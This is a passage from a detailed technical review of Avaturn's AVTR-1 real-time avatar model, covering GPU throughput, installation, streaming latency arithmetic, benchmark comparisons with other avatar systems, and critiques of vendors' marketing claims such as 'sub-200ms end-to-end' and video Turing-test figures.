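Some of the cards that pass have little time to spare. The 3070 finishes 20 ms early, but Kravtsov and colleagues measured that offline on a single chunk, and a game or a second monitor using the same card could take up the margin. The 4060 Ti has only 1 ms to spare on the first frame, because the streamer sends each request 100 ms before that frame is due and the card needs 99 ms to produce it.

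On most of these cards, the renderer spends about half of each request on work it does once per chunk. The 4060 Ti, for example, delivers the first frame in 99 ms and the remaining four in another 63 ms, or about 16 ms each. Subtracting 16 ms from the first frame's 99 ms leaves roughly 83 ms for processing the sound, generating the motion and warping the face. Longer chunks would spread some of this time over more frames, but the renderer would have to wait for more sound before starting.

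AVTR-1 is clearly not the fastest system of this general kind. It generates about 70 frames per second on an L40S and 55 on an A100. *Livatar-1* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports 141 for a talking-head generator from the avatar company Hedra, running on a single A10, an older and less powerful card than the L40S. Livatar uses much longer chunks, generating 24 frames, or almost a second of video at 25 frames per second, in 0.17 seconds. It also has less to process, because it animates a face from one voice. The paper leaves out the design for intellectual-property reasons, so it is hard to tell how much of the speed comes from the long chunks.

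### How many conversations fit on one card?

Avaturn doesn't publish measurements with several users on one card. The real-time factors allow a rough estimate, assuming that the card handles one request after another and loses no time switching between them:

| Card | Estimated simultaneous conversations | Share of the time the card is busy |
|---|---|---|
| L40S | 2 | 71% |
| A100 | 2 | 91% |
| RTX 4060 Ti | 1 | 81% |
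| RTX 3070 | 1 | 90% |
| L4, RTX 3060 Ti, RTX 4060 | 0 | Over 100% |

Three conversations on one L40S would need 213 ms of work every 200 ms, so the card couldn't quite keep up. At two conversations per card, 100 simultaneous callers would need 50 L40S or A100 cards. StreamAvatar would need 200 H800s for the same number of callers.

Even two conversations could exceed the streamer's 100 ms limit if their requests arrive together. On an A100, the second request would wait 91 ms for the first to finish and then need 54 ms for its own first frame, a total of 145 ms. Spacing the requests 100 ms apart would solve this. Starting each request earlier would also solve it, but would make replies slower.

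Processing two conversations in the same batch might be more efficient than alternating between them. The precompiled audio encoder accepts at most two streams of sound, and one conversation already uses both, so a developer would have to rebuild the encoder with a higher limit. Memory is unlikely to be a problem, because the engines take up 1.1 GB in total and each extra conversation adds only its 0.64 MB state and the cached data for its portrait.

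### Installing it

AVTR-1 needs an NVIDIA card from the Ampere generation or later, which for gaming cards means the RTX 30-series onwards. It also needs version 12 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and version 10 of TensorRT. The model card gives a short series of steps:

1. Copy the code from GitHub and install its dependencies with Pixi, a package manager.
2. Run `download_artifacts.py` to fetch the weights and default portraits.
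3. Run `build_engines.py` to compile the engines for the local card.
4. Run `run_local_stream.py` to start a conversation.

Messina wrote at launch that developers would be ready in 15 minutes, which may be realistic on a Linux machine with the right versions of everything. A business has more to do because the face detector's licence doesn't allow commercial use. The commands may have changed since May, because the precompiled version's instructions use a different command for the third step, `pixi run build-trt-engines`.

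Compiling the engines is the step most likely to go wrong. An engine contains code that TensorRT selected for one kind of hardware, so an engine copied from another computer may not load. NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility* explains that TensorRT checks the card's "compute capability", a version number for the hardware generation, and by default also requires the same version of TensorRT that built the engine.

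The precompiled engines on Hugging Face were built on an RTX 4060 Ti. They work on other 40-series cards but not on the 30-series or 50-series. An RTX 3070 owner therefore has to build the engines locally, even though the card is fast enough for AVTR-1.

TensorRT can also build engines that work on Ampere and every later generation. The build script for AVTR-1's motion generator has an option for this, but it is off by default. NVIDIA warns that such engines can be slower because they leave out optimisations for specific cards. The 3070 can lose only about a tenth of its speed and still run the model live, so compiling for the exact card is safer.

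Another common obstacle is a missing plugin. To warp the face, LivePortrait reads values from arbitrary points inside the three-dimensional feature volume. TensorRT has no built-in operation for this, so AVTR-1 uses a plugin called `grid_sample_3d`. The warping engine won't build if the plugin is missing or doesn't match the computer.

Avaturn includes the plugin only for Linux on ordinary Intel and AMD processors. Mikihands' *Porting Ditto TalkingHead (DGX Spark / ARM64) to TensorRT* describes converting Ditto, which uses the same warping network as AVTR-1, on an NVIDIA desktop computer with an ARM processor. The conversion succeeded after the developer compiled the plugin for ARM and replaced the supplied file.

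Windows users run into both problems. NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* states that engines don't transfer between Linux and Windows, and Avaturn's plugin doesn't work on Windows. The outside developer who made the 40-series engines compiled a Windows version of the plugin from its source code and published it with the engines. This version also supports the 30-series, so a Windows user with a 3070 can reuse it and build only the engines. The 50-series isn't on its list of supported cards, so owners of those cards will probably have to compile both the plugin and the engines.

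Downloading finished engines is quicker, but engine files contain executable code. NVIDIA advises developers never to load one from an untrusted source.

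## How the streamer keeps a conversation in time

The renderer needs 200 ms of new speech every 200 ms, but voice agents don't send it at that steady rate. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, the guide to one of the two voice agents AVTR-1 supports, describes a reply's audio as arriving in a series of "delta" events, each with the next stretch of sound. An agent might send two seconds of speech at once, then 40 ms, then nothing for a minute while the user talks, and the video has to continue throughout.

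The streamer sits between the two and evens out the supply. Kravtsov and colleagues calculate that this takes at least 305 ms for every reply, which is already more than the 200 ms Sherman promised end to end.

### Three components and a clock

The streamer has three main components, which run in parallel. The transport connects to the user's browser, receives the microphone audio and sends back the finished video. The conversation engine is an adapter that passes the user's speech to the voice agent, returns the agent's reply, and relays the agent's signal when the user interrupts. The rendering loop requests frames from the renderer, five at a time, throughout the session.

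The components communicate only through a shared message bus, so a developer can replace the voice agent or the transport without changing the rendering loop. The streamer includes adapters for two different kinds of agent: OpenAI's models, which go straight from speech to speech, and Cartesia Line, which chains transcription, a language model and speech synthesis.

An Avaturn representative said on Product Hunt that serving many users also requires code to manage the streams, automatic scaling, and a fleet of graphics processors with spare capacity. The representative said the company planned to release the stream-management code later.

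All three components use the same clock. It starts when the transport sends the first frame, so it excludes the time spent connecting the call and loading the model.

The clock also adjusts for late frames. Suppose a frame is due at 12.00 seconds but arrives 70 ms late. The transport sends it immediately, and the clock subtracts 70 ms from its reading, so every subsequent frame is due 70 ms later than it would have been. The user sees a 70 ms pause, and then the conversation continues at normal speed.

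The streamer never skips frames or speeds up playback to catch up. Each frame travels with its own 40 ms of speech, so skipping one would also cut a piece out of a word.

### Cutting speech into equal windows

The rendering loop has two speech schedulers that cut the audio, one for the avatar's voice and one for the user's. Speech arrives in segments, each with a start marker, fragments of sound and an end marker.

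Before each request to the renderer, the scheduler prepares a present window of 200 ms and a future window of 205 ms. It moves the first 200 ms of the old future window into the present window. The remaining 5 ms becomes the start of the new future window, and the scheduler fills the other 200 ms from the queue of waiting speech. The model therefore uses all speech in the future window to look ahead for one cycle before animating it.

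Four rules govern how the scheduler fills the space:

1. If a segment is just starting and the queue can't fill the window, the scheduler puts silence in front of the speech.
2. If a fragment is too long for the space left, the scheduler cuts it and returns the rest to the front of the queue.
3. When a segment ends, silence fills what remains of the window. Between segments, the whole window is silence.
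4. A new segment can't start in a window where another one ends.

A short reply might arrive as fragments of 120, 250 and 90 ms, with only the first in the queue when the scheduler starts. Under rule 1, the first window gets 80 ms of new silence and then the 120 ms fragment. Under rule 2, the next window takes 200 ms of the second fragment, leaving 50 ms. The third window gets those 50 ms, the final 90 ms and, under rule 3, 60 ms of silence. If the agent starts another segment immediately, the scheduler holds it until the fourth window under rule 4. This adds a short delay, but the scheduler never has to fit silence between two pieces of speech in one window.

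None of the rules covers a shortage in the middle of a segment. If the next fragment is late, the scheduler waits, the request goes out late, and the clock turns the delay into a pause. Kravtsov and colleagues chose to pause rather than fill the gap with silence because silence in the middle of a word would be unlike the speech in the training data. The drawback is that the whole picture stops, perhaps with the avatar's mouth half open.

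A bad connection on the user's side can also freeze the avatar. The transport starts and ends the user's segments based on whether microphone data is available, not whether anyone is talking, so a microphone that stays on produces one long segment. If the data falls behind, the user's scheduler waits too, and the avatar can stop halfway through its own sentence.

### When the user interrupts

The voice agent determines whether the user has interrupted. Cartesia Line, for example, triggers an interruption by default when the user starts to speak. After an interruption, the scheduler discards the speech still in its queue, but speech that has already entered a window plays to the end.

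This can leave the agent with a wrong record of the conversation. Suppose the avatar is saying, "There's a flight at six, and another at nine with a stop in Madrid," and the traveller cuts in after "six". An agent that produces speech faster than real time has already generated the whole sentence, so its record includes the Madrid flight. If the traveller then asks, "Is there anything later?", the agent might answer as though it had already offered the later flight.

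To prevent this, the scheduler reports how much of the current segment it admitted and which segments it discarded completely. The conversation engine passes the report to the agent, which can delete the part nobody heard. The report measures sound and doesn't include words, so the agent has to work out where in the sentence the avatar stopped. OpenAI has a "truncate" message for this, which also deletes the unheard text from the agent's transcript.

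The scheduler also attaches playback times to its start, end and interruption events. If an app lights up the avatar's name when the avatar starts talking, the light comes on with the voice instead of 400 ms early.

### How long a reply waits

Kravtsov and colleagues call the delay that the streamer adds to a reply the response latency contribution, or RLC. It runs from the moment the streamer receives the first fragment until it sends the first frame with that speech. It has four parts:

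$$\text{RLC} = T_{\text{wait}} + T_{\text{pad}} + T_{\text{present}} + T_{\text{lead}}$$

- $T_{\text{wait}}$ is the wait for the next cycle. Cycles start every 200 ms, so it can be anything from 0 to 200 ms.
- $T_{\text{pad}}$ is the silence in front of the speech. It is at least 5 ms, because of the piece left over from the previous window, and approaches 205 ms if the first fragment is tiny.
- $T_{\text{present}}$ is the 200 ms that the speech spends in the future window before its promotion to the present.
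- $T_{\text{lead}}$ is the 100 ms head start that each request gets, so that the first frame is ready in time. The other four can finish while the chunk is already playing.

Suppose the first fragment contains 120 ms of speech, the next cycle starts 60 ms later, and nothing else has arrived by then.

| Time since the fragment arrived | What happens |
|---|---|
| 60 ms | A cycle starts. The future window gets 85 ms of silence and 120 ms of speech. |
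| 160 ms | The frames from this cycle start playing. The avatar is still silent. |
| 260 ms | The next cycle moves the speech into the present window, and the renderer animates it. |
| 360 ms | The new frames start playing, beginning with the 85 ms of silence. |
| 445 ms | The reply becomes audible. |

The four parts are 60, 85, 200 and 100 ms, which add up to 445.

The minimums of the parts add up to 305 ms and the maximums to 705 ms. Kravtsov and colleagues expect a practical maximum in the mid-600s, because speech synthesis rarely produces a first fragment shorter than a few tens of milliseconds.

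The derivation assumes that speech arrives at least as fast as real time, which implies a lower maximum. If the first fragment has waited 190 ms, the queue must contain at least 190 ms of speech, which leaves room for at most 15 ms of padding. The wait and the padding together therefore can't exceed 205 ms. The true maximum is 505 ms, unless the voice agent is too slow to play without gaps anyway.

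The equivalent measure for an interruption is the interruption latency contribution (ILC), the time from the agent's signal to the end of the avatar's speech. The signal waits up to 200 ms for the next cycle. Speech already in the future window still moves to the present and plays in full, which takes 200 ms, and the lead adds 100 ms. Silence fills the rest of the new future window, so the padding is always 5 ms. The ILC therefore ranges from 305 to 505 ms.

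These ranges apply only if the agent marks where its speech starts and stops. An agent that sends continuous audio, including silence, would produce one segment lasting the whole session, so Rule 1 would never apply to an individual reply.

### The listening avatar is late too

The user's voice passes through the same kind of scheduler, but Kravtsov and colleagues don't work out how this affects listening. Microphone sound arrives in real time, so the newest sound is always at the end of the future window. That point plays 505 ms after the request goes out, the sum of 100 ms of lead, 200 ms of present and 205 ms of future.

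The motion generator therefore treats each of the user's words as happening about half a second later than it did. It can look ahead, but it was trained on recordings of real listeners, who seldom react to a word before they hear it. If a person would wince 400 ms after hearing "root canal", the avatar would probably wince after about 900 ms, plus the time to cross the network. Even if the brow lift in Sherman's example works, it would probably come a word or more after the third.

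Pauses could make this worse. Kravtsov and colleagues write that repeated delays shift the timeline without adding latency, which is true of replies. But the microphone keeps recording while the picture is frozen, and none of the scheduler's rules drops the extra sound. After three pauses of 100 ms, the avatar would therefore seem to be listening another 300 ms behind the user, until a break in the microphone data let it catch up. Timing the avatar's reactions over a long call with a poor connection would show whether this happens.

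### Faster designs that Avaturn rejected

The streamer could wait for a full 200 ms of speech instead of padding a short first fragment. In the example above, this would reduce the padding from 85 ms to 5 ms but add another 200 ms cycle, so the reply would start after 565 ms instead of 445 ms.

The streamer could also put the silence after the fragment instead of before it, so the reply would start after only 365 ms. But the user would hear 120 ms of speech, an 80 ms gap and then the rest, so "certainly" might come out as "cer...tainly". Kravtsov and colleagues rejected this because of the gap and because the motion generator had not been trained on speech with such gaps.

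When a user interrupts, the streamer could discard the speech in the future window as well as the queue, which would stop the avatar about 200 ms sooner. But the model has already used that speech to generate the frames now on screen, so the lips might start closing for a "b" that never comes. I find this argument less convincing than the other two, since people who are interrupted also break off mid-word, and an odd lip movement may bother users less than an avatar that keeps talking. Kravtsov and colleagues don't report testing this alternative.

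The lead is the easiest part to change. An L40S produces its first frame in 42 ms, so a lead of 50 ms would probably be enough and would make every reply 50 ms faster. Kravtsov and colleagues suggest that a future version could measure recent render times and choose a lead long enough for 99% of requests.

Shorter chunks would shorten the wait for the next cycle but wouldn't lower the minimum. The 200 ms of promotion and 5 ms of padding add up to 205 ms, exactly the length of the future window, so the look-ahead and the lead set the minimum. Chen and Liu's DyStream needs only 60 ms of look-ahead for the avatar's voice, so a streamer designed around DyStream could in principle start replies much sooner.

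### Ten exchanges with each agent

Kravtsov and colleagues measured these delays with both supported voice agents. For each agent, they used the first ten exchanges that included both a reply and an interruption. The table gives averages in milliseconds, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| | OpenAI Realtime API | Cartesia Line |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, for replies | 86 (10–187) | 110 (19–193) |
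| Padding, for replies | 5 (always) | 45 (5–125) |
| Promotion | 200 | 200 |
| Lead | 99 | 99 |
| **Total for replies (RLC)** | **390 (315–491)** | **454 (426–497)** |
| **Total for interruptions (ILC)** | **363 (310–409)** | **393 (345–473)** |

The slowest of the 20 replies took 497 ms, just inside the lower maximum of 505.

Ten exchanges are enough to check the arithmetic because the delays follow from fixed rules. In every exchange, the sum of the four parts matched the total to within a millisecond. If Kravtsov and colleagues had left out a source of delay, it would probably have shown up as a gap between the two.

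The sample is less useful for comparing the agents. Cartesia's replies took 64 ms longer on average, of which 40 ms was padding and 24 ms was waiting. The padding difference is probably real, because OpenAI's first fragments filled the window all ten times and Cartesia's often didn't. The waiting difference could easily be chance. If replies arrive at random points in the 200 ms cycle, the average of ten waits is typically about 18 ms from the true mean, so two agents with identical behaviour could differ by 24 ms.

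Ten exchanges are also too few to show how often replies stall. If one reply in 20 stalled because a fragment was late, ten exchanges would have a 60% chance of including no stalls. Kravtsov and colleagues exclude stalls from their derivation and don't say how common they are, although a user would notice a frozen face more than an extra 50 ms of silence.

### A budget for the whole reply

The user also has to wait for the voice agent and the network. To estimate the total, Kravtsov and colleagues put their average for Cartesia into a budget made up mostly of other people's figures:

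| Stage | Time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| User's microphone to streamer | 114 ms | Borrowed |
| Streamer to voice agent | 5 ms | Assumed |
| Transcribing the user and detecting that they have finished | 300 ms | Borrowed |
| Language model's first output | 650 ms | Borrowed |
| Assembling the first sentence | 20 ms | Borrowed |
| First sound from speech synthesis | 120 ms | Borrowed |
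| Voice agent to streamer | 5 ms | Assumed |
| Streamer (RLC) | 454 ms | Measured |
| Streamer to user's loudspeaker | 89 ms | Borrowed |
| **Total** | **1,757 ms** | |

The voice agent accounts for 1,090 ms, or 62% of the total. Avaturn itself measured only the streamer's 454 ms, about a quarter. The two assumed figures hold only if the streamer and voice agent are in the same cloud region.

The borrowed figures come from the June 2026 revision of a guide for voice-agent developers. The previous year's edition, *Voice AI & Voice Agents* (2025), gives the same total for the other stages but puts the language model at 350 ms instead of 650 ms. It recommends aiming for 800 ms from the end of the user's speech to the start of the reply, and the revision raises this to 1,500 ms. Without an avatar, the stages in the 2026 budget add up to 1,293 ms, which is within the new target, but adding the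 avatar puts the total 257 ms over it.

The total of 1,293 ms looks reasonable for a voice agent alone. Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025) sets a target of 1,115 ms and an upper limit of 1,400 for the same journey. According to Codebridge, a software company, a separate benchmark of five telephone platforms found typical delays of 1,296 to 1,740 ms. Adding an avatar to those would bring the total to roughly 1.8 to 2.2 seconds. (Telephone networks may be slower than web calls, so this is only a rough guide.)

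The real total is probably a little higher than 1,757 ms, because the outbound stages cover only sound. A video call also has to compress, decompress and display the picture, and the streamer sends sound and picture together.

All of these delays are long by human standards. Picovoice's *Voice UX* cites a 2009 study of ten languages in which the typical gap between speakers was about 200 ms. Kravtsov and colleagues recommend that developers who want a faster avatar start with the voice agent. Removing the streamer's entire delay would still leave about 1.3 seconds.

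The same figures give a rough estimate of how long the avatar keeps talking after the user interrupts. With the OpenAI agent, the user's voice takes 119 ms to reach the agent, the signal takes 5 ms to come back, the streamer takes 363 ms to stop, and the last of the speech takes 89 ms to reach the user. The user and the avatar would talk over each other for about 576 ms, plus the time the agent needs to recognise the interruption.

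### "Sub-200ms end-to-end"

Sherman's launch claim of "sub-200ms end-to-end" is wrong. The streamer alone takes at least 305 ms, and the estimate for a complete reply is nearly nine times the claimed figure. Better hardware couldn't bring the delay under 200 ms, because the look-ahead would still take 205 ms even if the graphics card produced frames instantly and needed no lead.

An Avaturn representative gave a much closer figure in a reply on Product Hunt, saying that the model's side of the pipeline takes 300 ms because it waits for future sound, and that the voice agent and network add further delay. The 300 ms figure is near the minimum that Kravtsov and colleagues later derived, although the averages they measured are 90 to 154 ms higher.

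Avaturn hasn't explained where the 200 ms figure came from. It may come from the model card, where Avaturn notes that a graphics card must generate each chunk in under 200 ms to keep up with playback. Someone may have reported that hardware requirement as the response time of the whole system. The RTX 4060 doesn't meet even the hardware requirement.

Avaturn is not the only company to quote a partial figure. *Voice AI & Voice Agents* describes the practice as common among AI platforms and generally not malicious, since the time a model takes to run is the easiest thing for its provider to measure. Nygate, in a draft for the internet standards body IETF, separates the figures that operators report for individual components from the delay a caller observes. But "end-to-end" usually means the delay a caller observes, and a developer who planned a product around 200 ms would find that delay much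 longer.

### How BASE handles the same problem

Yang, Jiang and Liao, in *BASE* (November 2026), describe another layer that gives a voice agent a face, but it animates a full-body 3D character instead of a photo. Like Avaturn's streamer, it works with different voice agents. It needs only their audio, whereas Avaturn's streamer also needs the agent to mark where its speech starts and stops and to signal interruptions.

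Speech can arrive unevenly. AVTR-1 starts a reply as soon as its rules allow and pauses if the speech runs out, whereas BASE delays the start of each reply to build up a reserve of speech. BASE always adds a margin of about 0.2 seconds, plus another second for an agent that sends its speech in one-second pieces.

Yang and colleagues tested the reserve with one such agent, MiniCPM-o. Without the extra second, 23 of 24 replies broke off for 140 ms shortly after they began. With it, none of the 23 replies broke off, but the typical reply started half a second later. AVTR-1 has no such reserve, so with the same agent it would probably freeze briefly near the start of almost every reply. BASE's slower start seems the better choice for an agent like this.

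Yang and colleagues also measured the complete delay, from the end of the user's question to the first frame with sound, which Kravtsov and colleagues only estimated. They asked each of five voice agents ten questions:

| Voice agent | Typical total delay | Part added by BASE |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 1.31 s | 0.75 s |
| Cascade (separate transcription, language and speech models) | 1.47 s | 0.24 s |
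| Gemini Live | 1.61 s | 0.34 s |
| FLM-Audio | 2.09 s | 0.75 s |
| MiniCPM-o | 2.97 s | 1.01 s |

Avaturn's estimate of 1.76 seconds for AVTR-1 falls within this range. BASE adds less delay than AVTR-1's streamer when the agent delivers speech quickly, as Gemini Live does. BASE adds more with PersonaPlex and FLM-Audio, which send speech in 80 ms steps, because it needs 0.67 seconds of sound before it can generate its first movements. AVTR-1's rules would limit the delay with those two agents to about half a second.

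BASE also switches between separate states for idling, listening and speaking, while AVTR-1 runs one model all the time. BASE leaves its listening state after 700 ms of silence, so in tests where the user paused for one second in the middle of a question, the character dropped its listening pose every time. Because AVTR-1 has no separate listening state, its avatar can keep looking attentive while the user searches for a word.

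BASE is quicker to stop talking. It detects the user's voice itself and cuts the reply off after a typical 0.28 seconds, counted from when the user starts speaking. AVTR-1 takes longer than that even when the count starts at the voice agent's signal. But BASE's simple detector also stops for sounds that aren't interruptions, as Yang and colleagues found with PersonaPlex:

| Sound while the avatar was talking | Replies cut off |
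|---|---|
| A real interruption | 10 of 10 |
| The user saying "yeah" | 5 of 5 |
| The avatar's own voice, echoing into the microphone | 10 of 15 |
| Other people chatting | 5 of 10 |
| White noise | 0 of 15 |

Yang and colleagues recommend headphones or echo cancellation. Neither would help with a listener's "yeah", which people say as feedback without wanting the speaker to stop. AVTR-1 could do better or worse with this depending on the voice agent, because its streamer acts on every interruption signal it receives. A developer who wants the avatar to keep talking through a "yeah" has to choose or configure an agent that can distinguish it from a real interruption.

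## Image quality, lip synchronisation and the state-of-the-art claim

Sherman didn't name the "key benchmarks" behind the state-of-the-art claim in the Product Hunt launch post, but sent readers to a project page for the full paper and "reproducible benchmarks". The performance figures that Kravtsov and colleagues gave on the model card at launch were for speed, which isn't what most people would take the claim to mean. It is still unclear which results Sherman meant, so the September report is the best available check.

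The claim in that report is narrower and not quite consistent. Kravtsov and colleagues write in the introduction that AVTR-1 leads the dyadic models they tested in visual quality, lip synchronisation and listening, but in the abstract they call it only "competitive" in lip synchronisation. Their results agree with the abstract.

### The test

The test set, SI-184, consists of 184 videos of improvised conversations from the test portion of Meta's Seamless Interaction dataset. The videos total 11.9 hours and last between 138 and 346 seconds each, with a median of just under four minutes. Kravtsov and colleagues excluded two other videos because they showed people acting out something physical instead of conversing. Those two were the two sides of a single interaction, so the 184 probably come from about 92 conversations, with one video for each side.

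Each system animated one participant using that person's recorded voice. The dyadic systems also received the other participant's voice. Kravtsov and colleagues compared the generated video with the real recording.

AVTR-1 had six competitors. Two were the dyadic systems DyStream and Avatar Forcing, and the other four were talking-head generators:

- Ditto (2025) generates motion with diffusion.
- FLOAT (2025) generates motion with flow matching. Its first author, Taekyung Ki, also led the work on Avatar Forcing.
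- SoulX Lite and SoulX Pro are two versions of SoulX-FlashHead (2026), which its developers designed to stream a talking head indefinitely.

The talking-head generators get no information about the other person, but this hardly puts them at a disadvantage on image quality or lip synchronisation, which have little to do with what that person is saying.

### What the five scores measure

**FID** (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares a collection of generated frames with a collection of real ones. An image-recognition network converts every frame into a list of features, and the formula compares the averages and the spread of the two collections:

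$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated frames, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the features vary. A lower FID is better. With only one feature, FID would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the spreads. If the real frames average 5 with a spread of 2, and the generated frames average 4 with a spread of 1.5, the FID is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

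FID treats each frame as a separate picture, so shuffling a video's frames would make it unwatchable without changing its FID.

**FVD** (Fréchet Video Distance) applies the same formula to short clips, using features from a network that recognises actions in video. It therefore penalises jerky or unnatural movement, and lower scores are better. But it ignores sound, so an avatar that smoothly mouthed the wrong sentence could still score well.

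**CSIM** measures how closely the generated face resembles the original person. A face-recognition network, ArcFace, converts the generated and original faces into lists of numbers, and CSIM is the cosine similarity between them. A perfect match scores 1. The easiest way for a model to score high is to keep the portrait still, because the face then stays the same as the original.

**LSE-D and LSE-C** come from SyncNet, a network that learned which mouth movements go with which sounds. The usual calculation shifts the sound relative to the video and measures the mismatch at each offset. LSE-D is the smallest mismatch, so lower is better. LSE-C is the median mismatch minus the smallest, so higher is better and means that one alignment stands out more clearly.

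Because the calculation looks for the best offset, lips that are always a tenth of a second late can score as well as lips that are on time, though a viewer might well notice the delay.

### The results

The arrows show which direction is better.

| System | Audio from both people | LSE-D ↓ | LSE-C ↑ | FID ↓ | FVD ↓ | CSIM ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVTR-1 | Yes | 7.08 | 3.28 | 14.3 | 76.8 | 0.94 |
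| Avatar Forcing (modified) | Yes | 7.32 | 2.41 | 14.4 | 85.8 | 0.77 |
| DyStream | Yes | 6.57 | 3.21 | 43.1 | 119.4 | 0.87 |
| Ditto | No | 7.12 | 3.11 | 16.0 | 113.6 | 0.95 |
| FLOAT | No | 6.99 | 2.93 | 11.7 | 83.2 | 0.90 |
| SoulX Lite | No | 6.74 | 3.38 | 12.1 | 89.3 | 0.91 |
| SoulX Pro | No | 7.35 | 3.09 | 9.4 | 53.6 | 0.93 |

AVTR-1 has the best score of the three dyadic systems on all three visual measures, but the size of its lead varies a lot. It is effectively tied with Avatar Forcing on FID, at 14.3 against 14.4, and Kravtsov and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. Its FVD score is about 10% lower, and its identity score is much higher, at 0.94 against 0.77.

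On lip sync, DyStream is clearly better on LSE-D and AVTR-1 is very slightly better on LSE-C. If Kravtsov and colleagues used the standard calculation, adding the two scores gives the median mismatch across alignments, which is 10.36 for AVTR-1 and 9.78 for DyStream. So DyStream's lips fit the sound better at the best alignment, but also at the wrong ones, and its best alignment stands out slightly less. I wouldn't conclude much from that either way without asking people to watch the videos.

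When the talking-head generators are included, AVTR-1 does not rank first on any metric. It is second of seven on FVD, CSIM and LSE-C, and fourth on FID and LSE-D. SoulX Pro's FID and FVD are about a third lower than AVTR-1's, and SoulX Lite beats AVTR-1 on FID and both lip-sync scores. For an avatar that only gives presentations, one of the SoulX models would be the better choice on these numbers, if the developer's hardware can run it.

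The identity scores probably depend more on the renderer than on Avaturn's motion generator. Ditto and AVTR-1 have the two highest scores, and both use LivePortrait's network to warp the features of a real photo. AVTR-1's avatars also move their heads less than real people do, which makes it easier to keep the face recognisable.

AVTR-1 had the best visual scores of three dyadic systems on recorded English conversations, but its lip synchronisation results were mixed. These are respectable results for a 153-million-parameter model that runs on a gaming card, but they don't support the product description's claim that AVTR-1 is the best real-time avatar model in the world.

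It's also hard to judge how good the lip synchronisation is in absolute terms, because Kravtsov and colleagues don't give a score for the real recordings. All seven systems have an LSE-C between 2.4 and 3.4. DyStream scored more than twice as high in Chen and Liu's own tests, on what appears to be the same measure, possibly because SI-184 contains long stretches in which the animated person is silent. Whatever the reason, a score of 3.28 here can't be compared with a score from another paper.

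### How fair was the comparison?

The released version of Avatar Forcing generates at most 30 seconds of video, so Kravtsov and colleagues raised the limit to 600 seconds and extended the range of positions the model uses to track its place in a sequence. They mark the modified version with an asterisk throughout.

Every video in SI-184 is at least 138 seconds long, so Avatar Forcing ran for more than four times its original limit in every test. Drift that would not appear in a short clip could explain part of its weak identity score. But live conversations often last longer than 30 seconds, so a developer choosing a model today would face the same problem. Rescoring all seven systems on only the first 30 seconds of each video would show how much the change matters.

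DyStream's FID of 43.1 is also odd. It is three times as high as the other dyadic scores, even though DyStream has the best lip synchronisation by LSE-D. Kravtsov and colleagues don't explain the score or say whether they measured FID on the whole frame or only the face. This could matter, because AVTR-1 copies most of the shoulders and clothes from a real photo.

Avaturn chose both the competitors and the test. The report compares AVTR-1 with two of the three earlier real-time dyadic systems it cites, leaving out ARIG. It also leaves out whole-frame generators such as StreamAvatar. In Avaturn's favour, it included two SoulX models that beat AVTR-1 on several measures. The test recordings are public and, according to Sherman's launch post, the GitHub repository includes evaluation code, so competitors could run their own version of the test.

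More importantly, the comparison includes no commercial systems and no human ratings of the videos. The September results therefore don't test an Avaturn representative's launch-day claim that AVTR-1 matches or exceeds proprietary competitors. DyStream's LSE-D is 0.51 better than AVTR-1's, but without human ratings, developers can't tell whether viewers would notice the difference.

An independent test would help with both, but none seems to be public for AVTR-1's image quality or lip synchronisation.

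### Tavus and the "video Turing test"

Tavus, another San Francisco company, has since made a bigger claim for its Griffin model, announced on 1 October 2026. According to Tavus' *Griffin*, 48% of participants in a live study believed after a one-minute video call that they had talked to a real person, compared with at most 2% for earlier systems. Tavus calls this passing the real-time video Turing test.

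*首个通过“视频图灵测试”的模型来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, describes the study design in more detail. Tavus recruited people through an outside research platform and told them they would talk to another participant for a minute about what they were most looking forward to that year. Afterwards, they rated the other party on several qualities. Tavus waited until the last question to ask whether they had suspected the other party might not be a real person.

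Of the 54 people who talked to Griffin-Lite, the preview version, 26 took it for a human, compared with 1 of 41 for Tavus's previous system. Most people who noticed something wrong did so within the first 20 seconds.

The difference between the two systems is far too large to be due to chance. The 48% is less precise. With 54 callers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 61%. Tavus also ran no calls with real humans for comparison, so we don't know how often these callers would have doubted a real person. If they would have doubted one in five, Griffin is closer to human than it appears from the 48% alone. But Tavus had told them to expect another participant, which presumably made them less suspicious.

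Griffin is also a different kind of product from AVTR-1, which supplies only a face. Griffin takes in the user's voice and picture, decides what to say, and generates the speech, face, body and background. In a test like Tavus's, AVTR-1 could fail because the voice agent took two seconds to answer or made a dull remark, so the result would be weak evidence about AVTR-1 itself.

(Tavus's own history is a good reason to be careful with superlatives. On its research page, Tavus described Phoenix-4.5, the face model in its previous system, as "the closest AI has ever come" to passing the face-to-face Turing test. That was on 10 September. Three weeks later the company published the 2% figure for the system that uses it.)

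### HeyGen's 84.4%

HeyGen claims that its Avatar 6 is "84.4% indistinguishable" from real footage, but Avatar 6 did not fool 84.4% of viewers.

HeyGen showed raters a real clip and an Avatar 6 clip side by side, with the same sentence and audio, and asked which was real. They chose the avatar in 42.2% of 270 answers. Raters who couldn't tell the difference would choose it 50% of the time, so HeyGen doubles the figure so that a perfect score is 100%.

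The doubled number, 84.4%, can be read as the share of answers that are coin flips, if the rest come from raters who can definitely tell which clip is real. Half of the coin flips, or 42.2% of all answers, would pick the avatar, and the 15.6% from raters who can tell would all pick the real clip. Real raters are surely not divided so neatly.

HeyGen also showed clips one at a time and asked whether each was real:

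| Clip | Judged real | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real recording | 78.9% | 612 |
| Avatar 6 with the person's own voice | 65.1% | 304 |
| Avatar 6 with a HeyGen voice | 56.5% | 308 |

The first row is the control that Tavus's study lacked, and it shows that people looking for fakes reject about a fifth of real recordings. The other two rows come from the same avatar model with different voices. Changing the voice lowered the share of clips that people judged real by almost nine percentage points. AVTR-1's voice always comes from a separate voice agent, so any test that asks people whether the whole performance seems real will partly test that agent.

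### Why these numbers don't form a ranking

The three results answer different questions:

| | AVTR-1 | Griffin-Lite | Avatar 6 |
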